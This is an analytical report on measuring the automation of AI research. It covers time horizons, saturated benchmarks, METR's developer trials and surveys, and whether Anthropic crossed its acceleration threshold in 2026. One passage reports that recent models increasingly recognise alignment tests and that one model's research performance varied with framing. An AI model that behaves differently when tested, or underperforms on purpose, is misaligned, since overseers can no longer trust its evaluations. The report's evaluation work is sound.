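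That is somewhat reassuring, but the average over 16 points can be low even if the last few gains are large. Suppose the example laboratory's models improve by 16 points while AI's share of the work rises in equal steps from zero to 94%. Research becomes about 7% more productive per point on average, well below the 15% needed. But the gain is 3% for the first point and 22% for the last. The gain per point passes 15% as AI's share rises from 82% to 88%, before progress has doubled.

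The even steps are a guess, and the 15% is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising. In a July note on the paper, METR (2026) adds that the evidence for the bottlenecks isn't overwhelming and that an extended, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. To know how close it was, a company would have to measure what each new model added to its research, because the average since 2025 could look safe until very late.

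## What task tests, staff surveys and company records show about partial automation

In the worked example, AI's share of the work and the labour multiplier were given. A real company has to estimate both, mainly from tests of what models can do alone, staff surveys and records of its own work. Records are the most useful for detecting piecemeal automation, because they can show work passing from people to AI. Tests are better at showing that AI hasn't met a threshold than that it has, and showing that it hasn't becomes harder as models improve. A company can ask its staff the right question in a survey, but people find it hard to answer accurately.

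### How a time horizon is measured

Time horizons, the measure behind the proposed two-month limit for OpenAI, put very different tasks on one scale: how long they take a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the next step, which is to fit a logistic curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a human expert needs. The curve can be written as

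p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours succeeds on about 98% of one-hour tasks and 80% of ten-hour tasks, so its 80% time horizon is ten hours.

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could do four-minute software tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks a year after that. A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, and the model may need only minutes to do it.

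Longer horizons let a company hand over larger pieces of work, so the measure responds to progress toward automation. But it doesn't show how much of a researcher's job consists of tasks like those in the test.

### What a saturated test hides

A test is saturated when models score close to the maximum. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that a very good model and an extremely good one can then both score 100%, so the test can't distinguish them. If β is 1 and a test includes 20 tasks that each take a person eight hours, a model with a 40-hour horizon should pass about 17 of them, and a model with a 400-hour horizon nearly all 20. Luck or a few faulty tasks could hide that three-task gap, even though the horizons differ tenfold. Anthropic notes that faulty questions often keep scores below 100% even on saturated benchmarks.

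Models can saturate a test quickly. Their scores on SWE-bench rose from the low single digits to saturation in two years. On CORE-Bench, where a model tries to reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code, scores rose from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months.

Once models pass nearly all the tasks in a test, the score can't show how much of the job people still do. Suppose the kinds of task in the test make up 60% of a researcher's work. The score stays near the top whether people still do the other 40% or models have taken over all but 5% of the job.

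A high score can also overstate how much of the tested work AI can take over. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that even when code changes by recent AI agents pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic checks, project maintainers would reject roughly half of them, leaving someone to repair or redo the work.

Developers can write harder tests, but the cost keeps rising. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost around a hundred thousand dollars, which shocked many academics in 2024. Today even timing two people on a set of very long tasks can be a major expense. The post cites Anthropic's survey about replacing an entry-level researcher as an example of what developers do when their tests can no longer rule out a capability.

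### METR's November 2026 update

METR was running out of hard tasks by early 2026. Most tasks in its original set took human contractors eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even an expanded set as "nearly saturated". For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model that April, METR could give only a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks it estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, some of which require the judgement needed to automate AI research.

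*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of tasks models can finish has kept doubling, roughly every 3.6 months.

The models did much worse on judgement. In one task, they designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People have many useless ideas too, so how bad the first result is depends on how often human proposals succeed. But it fits Anthropic's observation in June that Claude was still far behind people at choosing goals.

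These results are what piecemeal automation should look like partway through. AI can do a week of well-specified work but often can't decide which work is worth doing. The judgement tasks support a finding that AI can't replace researchers, but they don't show how much of the other work AI has taken over, so METR's objection to Anthropic's February report applies here too.

Measuring this is getting harder, partly because METR needs to know how long the tasks take people. For some tasks, nobody succeeded, so METR had to estimate the time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons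 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is a little over four months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The trend is therefore much better evidence than any one model's horizon, but it could also be biased if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

Open-ended work is also harder to grade, because a program can't decide whether a new evaluation is useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can easily train models to do better. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

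Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Another study in METR's *Notes*, from November, found that recent models are getting better at telling tests of alignment from tests of capability, often by noticing that the setting looks fake. The same month, OpenAI found that one of its models did research work better or worse depending on how the work was framed. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model was trying.

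### Twelve-minute tasks inside the companies

AI's time horizons look much shorter in companies' everyday work than METR's results suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work with an extrapolation of METR's results, both at 80% success. The extrapolation gives the best models as of 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about nine minutes. When Naam matches the models used inside each company, the gaps shrink to 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google.

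Some of the gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam estimates the longer horizons from a general capability score, not from METR's tests of those models. Real requests can also be vague, or impossible for anyone to complete. Still, Naam reasonably argues that tests favour tidy tasks and that a company's own work is better evidence of what AI can do there.

Short time horizons are weaker evidence against piecemeal automation than against replacement, because researchers can split a long project into short tasks and hand those over. To judge how far automation has gone, a company would also need to know how many of these tasks its researchers hand over and how much time they spend preparing the tasks, checking the work and combining the results.

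### Two trials of experienced developers

Unlike tests of AI working alone, a randomised trial can measure how much AI speeds people up. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took.

METR (2026) reports that the developers took 19% more time per task with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more. They believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, since the models of early 2025 could do far less than today's. The developers' mistaken belief is still a reason for caution about surveys, although Kwa attributes it partly to inexperience with AI, which no longer applies to staff at a company like Anthropic.

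METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten now took 18% less time with AI, which made them about 1.2 times as fast, but the interval runs from 38% less time to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. A small slowdown is therefore possible for both groups.

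METR considers these figures unreliable because developers avoided working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours.

Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 2 hours with AI and 2.2 hours without it, and a tenth that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. AI roughly doubles the developer's speed across all ten, but if the developer leaves the tenth out of the trial, the measured gain is only 10%.

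METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more developers. Some who took part ran several AI agents at once and struggled to say how long they had spent on any one task. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the trial shows, but can't say by how much.

People's unwillingness to work without AI is a serious problem for measuring piecemeal automation, because it grows as AI takes over more of the work. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. An AI company could run such experiments with its own staff, but it would lose some of the research they could have done with AI. It would lose less if it measured a baseline sooner.

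### What 349 technical workers reported

Surveys are much cheaper than trials. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI was helping them. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students.

METR asked about both speed and value. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, while value is how much more useful work a person gets done. If AI lets a researcher build a dashboard in one hour instead of 16, the gain in speed is 16x, but the gain in value may be small if the dashboard hardly matters to the project. The median reported gain was 3x for speed and, depending on the question, between 1.4x and 2x for value.

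The value question is close to a question about the labour multiplier, so it suits piecemeal automation well. On one version of it, respondents put their gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

The wording of METR's survey questions affected the answers considerably. METR asked how long respondents would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without it. The first and third questions should have given about the same result but didn't. If a company read OpenAI's High threshold as a doubling of researchers' productivity, the choice of question could decide whether AI had met it.

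Several kinds of evidence suggest that people overstate the gains. METR notes that surveys have tended to find larger gains than experiments have. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two of the value questions. It could see public output from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

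Surveys can also understate the gains from AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. METR leans toward thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but they may have overcorrected. Questions about speed can miss valuable work that nobody would have attempted without AI. They may also miss the time saved when an automated reviewer checks code that no person reads, because nobody remembers doing that work.

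METR has tried using records of work with AI to avoid relying on people's memories. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven METR staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. AI appeared to make the staff between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, but METR treats these estimates as upper bounds. They also cover only the tasks staff gave to AI, not their whole jobs.

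Anthropic's figures from early 2026 show that such estimates can differ widely. The median respondent in its survey on Claude Opus 4.6 reported being twice as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the total speed-up from coding models at 15–20% in February. If Amodei meant the pace of research, the square-root rule from the worked example implies a labour multiplier of only 1.3 to 1.4.

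In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. Their median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Redwood Research offered one possible reading of this figure, that the company would be equally happy without AI if every technical employee could do four hours of work in one. It isn't clear that the employees meant this. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat smaller but found the general picture plausible.

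METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, survey enough people, and include managers or productivity specialists. Managers may be better able to judge whether a team is producing more useful research or just more code.

### Eight times as much code

Company records can show changes in output without anyone having to imagine working without AI. Anthropic's June figures trace the eightfold rise in its engineers' code output. The amount of code each engineer merged per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025. By Kwa's figures, it was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. A company tracking this number would have seen a large change while AI was still far from replacing its staff.

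Anthropic has also published measurements that say more about the other tasks of AI research:

- On its most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.
- When Anthropic asks models to speed up the training code for a small AI model, a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 managed about three times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026.
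- Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would do next. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

These results show AI improving at running experiments and choosing next steps as well as at writing code. The result on choosing next steps is the most interesting because it concerns judgement, but Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been good, the models' suggestions were better than the researcher's only about 20% of the time. Claude also judged whether the sessions succeeded and how good the suggestions were, so a bias in its judgement could affect both results.

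### Why more code isn't the same as more research

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa estimated what it implies for researchers' productivity. In the simplest version of his model, a researcher's output depends on code and other work, and AI helps only with the code. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding (a different β from the one in the time-horizon formula), eight times as much code makes them 8^β times as productive. Kwa sets β at one half, which makes them about 2.8 times as productive.

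This estimate hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute (an elasticity of 0.5), researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have made them about 23 times as fast at coding to produce eight times as much code. They can spend the time saved on other work, and their productivity rises 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute (an elasticity of 2), they spend most of their time coding, so they need to be only 4.8 times as fast, and their productivity rises 2.9-fold.

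The share of time spent on coding matters much more. The simple formula gives a gain of 1.9 times if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 times if they spent 70%. Kwa says a fuller analysis should vary this share. Anthropic could estimate it by asking its staff how they spend their time or, better, by keeping records.

The other big uncertainty is how much the extra code adds, since AI may write more lines to do the same thing. Using a rough estimate from METR's first trial, Kwa considers a case in which AI-assisted code is 1.83 times as long. After adjusting for length, the eightfold increase in code becomes about 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, researchers are only about 1.8 to 2.1 times as productive. Kwa still estimates that they are 2.5 times as productive, partly because AI was already writing most of the code when code output rose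 from 2.5 to eight times its old level, so longer code can't easily explain that rise.

Even good code may do little for research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but the company had been operating without them, and counting them as four years of AI research would be a mistake.

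People outside Anthropic have disagreed about how common low-value code is. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of little value. A reader objected that this would mean the quality of the code Anthropic accepts had fallen a great deal. Anthropic's staff mostly think Claude's code is now about as good as theirs, which supports the objection, although well-written code can still be unnecessary.

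The share of work that AI does has the same problem. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that it doesn't account for how AI changes which work a company does. Suppose a team keeps doing 100 hours of work by hand and has AI do another 100 hours' worth that it would otherwise have skipped. AI's share is now 50%, but AI hasn't taken over any of the team's old work. To detect piecemeal automation, a company should record how many hours people still spend on each kind of task its researchers did before they had AI.

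### Met, or not ruled out

Evidence that tends to overstate AI's effect can still help show that a threshold hasn't been met. If the employees in Anthropic's March poll really were four times as productive, progress in the worked example would be 1.5 times the baseline, or 1.8 times if algorithms supply 80% of progress. Both figures are below the doubling in Anthropic's acceleration trigger, so the poll was fairly good evidence that AI hadn't met the trigger by March. A much higher answer would have shown only that Anthropic couldn't rule out that AI had met it.

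Evidence that tends to understate AI's effect is most useful when it shows a large one. Developers in METR's second trial withheld the tasks on which AI helped most. If the trial had still found that AI doubled their speed, that would have been strong evidence that AI was giving them an assistant's worth of help. The small gains it did find don't rule that out.

What a developer can conclude also depends on the kind of trigger:

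| Trigger | Evidence that could show AI has met it | Evidence that could rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Hours people spend on comparable work before and after AI; a trial that finds a large gain | Low answers in a survey about value |
| Acceleration | A sustained rise in the rate of progress, with evidence of AI's part in it | A steady or slowing rate of progress, if no rise is expected |
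| Replacement | Whole research projects that AI completes without help, across every kind of research the staff do | Failure on a task the job requires, when the model is trying and has good tools |

Task tests appear only in the bottom right of the table. Passing every available test removes a reason to doubt that a model could replace a research staff, but it can't show that the model could, because the model may still fail at something the tests leave out. Failing a test is weak evidence that a model hasn't met an assistance trigger, since an assistant doesn't have to be good at everything.

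Anthropic's records from June come closest to showing that a threshold had been met. Kwa's central estimate is that researchers were about 2.5 times as productive, and his less favourable assumptions give a figure close to two. If Anthropic had had a threshold like OpenAI's High, and had read it as a doubling of researchers' productivity, it could reasonably have found that AI had probably met it by the summer, and it certainly couldn't have ruled that out.

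Records of staff productivity alone can't show whether an acceleration trigger has been met. Capability indexes can show whether progress has sped up, but a company needs other records to show how much of the change came from AI. Outsiders seldom see those records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

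For now, many honest companies will therefore have to say that they can't rule out having crossed a threshold for automated research. OpenAI already acts on such findings in other areas. In 2025 it released GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent with stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that they would help people make biological weapons, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Under the same rule, a saturated test of research ability would be a reason to strengthen safeguards or collect better evidence.

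## Anthropic in autumn 2026: was the acceleration threshold crossed?

In August 2026, Anthropic came close to finding that it had met its threshold for automated research, but it explained its doubts only in the private version of its Risk Report. METR then spent eleven weeks examining the company's research and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. In November, Anthropic found that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. The acceleration threshold therefore did detect gradual automation, though probably some months late. Outsiders still can't see most of the evidence that AI caused the speedup.

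### The August Risk Report

*Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives four reasons the company had in April to think its models hadn't met the threshold. Anthropic could confidently trace its recent gains to advances by human researchers. Early claims that AI had produced large gains hadn't held up when the company investigated them. A fourfold rise in staff productivity doesn't make progress four times as fast. Finally, the measure of progress reflected the models that came before Mythos Preview. This last point should have worried Anthropic more than it reassured the company. If the best model is too new to have affected the figures, the pace of progress may be about to rise, and under the current policy an expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold.

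By August the case was weaker. Anthropic's new Risk Report assessed its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Model 2 appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, and that Anthropic had no plan to release it but wasn't slowing development broadly.

Anthropic's staff were using its best models extensively for research and engineering, according to a news story carried by the trading platform Webull, and Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into production. Anthropic judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI. It was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. It concluded that its models still didn't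 meet the threshold, but raised its rating of the risk from automated research to low, from very low in February.

This was a better argument than February's because it addressed how much faster Anthropic's research had become. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking acceleration short of full automation. But Anthropic now had less evidence to work with. A company has some reason to doubt that AI has transformed its research when models fail tests of research work, but once they pass, it has to judge the pace of its research directly.

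Anthropic was also less sure than its public report suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that report with the private version that METR read. Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", but its central estimate in the private version was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

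METR was right about the wording, since nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Under Anthropic's March 2025 policy, such doubt would probably have obliged the company to act as though its models had reached the level. Under version 3.4, the threshold counts as met only if Anthropic determines that it is, so the company can be unsure and still report that its models haven't met it.

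### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It also saw forecasts for a future model, which are especially relevant because an expected doubling can be enough to meet Anthropic's threshold. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

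Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records and on what the company's researchers told it about the models.

METR had much less information for its earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October. That review used only the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not do so, and it redacted nothing. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

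METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence that had persuaded it. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace could help its rivals do the same. METR also cautions that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to put it together.

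### Two years of progress in one

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that they determine the model's score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here, *a* sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A statistical fit then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best match all the scores. This puts models on one scale even if they were scored on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models link those benchmarks.

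This kind of index suits an acceleration trigger because it keeps working when individual benchmarks saturate, as long as developers keep adding harder ones. A doubling in the rate of progress means gaining twice as many points a year. This assumes that a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as it does lower down, which is hard to check.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimates Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising.

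In one alternative analysis, METR included models from all developers, and its estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is an error in the starting point. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case a comparison with those companies' models could understate Anthropic's progress. The second explanation casts less doubt on the headline estimate, but the public data don't show which is right.

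METR also limits its claim to well-specified tasks, while Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, which may have sped up by less.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team hadn't expected the acceleration to be substantial, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's published estimates had been rising toward METR's. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and a card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7. Mowshowitz attributes the step from 1.7 to 1.9 to the inclusion of newer internal models.

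### The "early warning threshold"

On the same day as the assessment, METR published a companion review of the August report's section on automated research. In it, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the 15 July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

The "early warning threshold" is almost certainly Anthropic's threshold for automated research itself, and in practice its acceleration trigger. Anthropic's policy has no threshold called that. The phrase could suggest a lower bar, like the two- to eight-hour checkpoint of 2025, but version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect a week before 15 July, has only one threshold for automated research. METR was also reviewing a section in which Anthropic's doubt was about a factor of two.

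METR's name for the threshold is still informative. The threshold provides early warning of catastrophe, since models can cross it while the risk remains low. But it is a late sign of automation, because a company meets it only once AI has transformed its research or is about to.

### "May imminently meet"

That same week, Anthropic stated in the filing for its initial public offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra quotes the phrase and takes it to refer to the policy's test for dramatic acceleration. Companies use such filings to warn investors about developments that could affect the business, so Anthropic's statement isn't a determination that it had met the threshold, but it does show that Anthropic thought one was close.

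As Zinner reported, Anthropic found in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It therefore never had to decide whether 1.9 was close enough to 2. An expected doubling is a modest forecast if models are already improving at nearly double the earlier rate and the next ones look likely to speed up research further.

Anthropic could have reasoned the same way in August. Its central estimate was already just below two, and its staff had begun working with models stronger than any available to the public. Anthropic believed the estimate was probably too high, which is a fair reason to wait, but readers of the public report could not judge how much weight that reason deserved. By November, Anthropic had three more months of data and a detailed outside assessment. It is unclear whether the data, the assessment or the forecasts changed its mind.

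### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that Anthropic didn't need a forecast, because the threshold "has already been crossed". METR found that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason it was still fast, and Cotra says these are the policy's two main requirements. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version.

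Most of Cotra's essay is about what a doubling implies for the people doing the research:

1. If AI speeds up only the methods and not the growth in training computing power, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. By the square-root rule from the worked example, the labour multiplier has to be the square of that speed-up, or about 4 to 9.
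3. As the easy ideas run out, the multiplier has to keep rising to hold that pace. Cotra's guess is that it is now about 10.

A multiplier of 10 is far more than giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people seldom get ten times as much done as one. Cotra compares it to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close.

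The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra derives the 10 from the doubling, so it can't also be evidence that progress doubled. The agreement also depends heavily on the square-root rule. If methods have to improve three times as fast, a labour exponent of 0.7 gives a multiplier of about 5, and an exponent of 0.3 gives one of about 39, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. A report of 12 would fit well within that range. People also tend to overstate how much AI helps them. In April, Redwood Research had considered even a true fourfold gain very unlikely.

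Cotra's figure of 10 also needs to be reconciled with Kwa's estimate that coding agents made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive in the second quarter. In the worked example, a rise from 2.5 to 10 requires AI's share of the work to grow from 63% to 95%. That would be very fast for half a year, though perhaps not impossible, since Anthropic's estimate of the share that Claude leads had risen from under 1% to 26% in the preceding six months.

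The 26% figure is hard to reconcile with the worked example, in which progress doubles only when AI does about 94% of the work. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since AI also does plenty of work that it doesn't "lead". The example may also be too strict, or AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. An 80% share would easily satisfy the policy's condition on causes.

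The condition on speed is harder to satisfy, because the pace has to be double what Anthropic would now expect without AI's help, as well as double its fastest earlier rate. Cotra mentions only the earlier rate when describing the threshold. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, other factors caused the rest, so progress without AI would also be somewhat faster than before. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the earlier rate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be 1.18. AI has therefore made progress only about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

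The table repeats this calculation for other values in METR's range. The last column uses the worked example to estimate how much faster researchers would have to work to produce AI's part of the increase.

| Overall pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI | Overall pace divided by pace without AI | Labour multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.6 | 6 |
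| 2.7 | 1.34 | 2.0 | 14 |
| 3.0 | 1.40 | 2.1 | 18 |

On these figures, Anthropic's pace would have to reach about 2.7 times its old rate to be double the rate expected without AI. METR's central estimate is well below that. The result would change if good ideas have become harder to find, because progress without AI might then have slowed to 0.95 times its old rate, and a pace of 1.9 times the old rate would be double that. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which scenario is closer to the truth, and the company may not know either.

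Cotra's claim that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold is therefore arguable, but the company's forecast of a doubling is better supported. The policy also requires that further acceleration seem likely. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent it over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

An assistance trigger would have been much less sensitive to all this. If OpenAI's High threshold means a labour multiplier of 2, every row of the table meets it, including the lowest figure in METR's range.

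### Reasoning models, chips and a short series of points

The best alternative explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts by a pseudonymous LessWrong user. When the first reasoning models arrived in 2024, the best models began improving roughly twice as fast on Epoch AI's public index. nostalgebraist breaks the trend down by company and finds that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same amount. In both cases, the change looks like a sudden shift from one steady pace to another.

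Nobody credited the first break to AI agents, which were still too weak to help much. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning, in which a developer trains a model on problems and rewards it for good answers. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break shouldn't be the same advance a year later. Each company seems to have doubled its pace once, whereas one might expect the frontier to have doubled its pace twice if AI were speeding up research across the industry.

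Epoch AI's findings make this a serious possibility. On three of the four measures it examined, separate trends for reasoning models and other models fitted the data best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A company that started training reasoning models late could therefore double its pace of improvement without any help from AI in its research.

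But Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well inside METR's baseline period, so nostalgebraist's explanation works only if the company scaled up this kind of training later. METR allows for other causes of the acceleration in late 2025 but thinks AI is now the larger cause. That would be consistent with new training methods starting the acceleration and AI sustaining it. Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for its view, so nostalgebraist can't answer them.

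The dispute also shows that the policy's baseline is unclear. Anthropic compares its pace with the fastest sustained rate "we've observed" without much help from AI, but doesn't specify whether other companies' progress counts. If it does, OpenAI's faster pace after 2024 could become the baseline, and Anthropic would have to progress faster to double it.

The available numbers don't settle the matter. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), puts the recent trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. On Epoch AI's index, the best models gained about 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived. If a point means the same on both scales, Anthropic was already progressing at the faster pace during the baseline period, and something else must explain the later doubling. But the scales may differ, and nostalgebraist finds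 from the public index that Anthropic's earlier pace was only a little above OpenAI's slow one.

Pretraining loss provides a partial check on whether reasoning training explains the acceleration. It measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so large-scale training in reasoning doesn't affect it. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, after OpenAI had published its own. If loss had also begun to fall faster in late 2025, reasoning training couldn't be the whole explanation. If loss had kept falling at the same rate, that would be weaker evidence, because AI may have helped most with the later stages of training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

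More computing power is a weaker explanation. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't account for the acceleration. But Tadepalli argues that growth in the computing power researchers use for experiments explains much of Anthropic's speed-up. If so, it is hard to separate the contributions of AI agents and chips, because faster researchers are a reason to buy more chips, and neither alone would have produced as large a speed-up.

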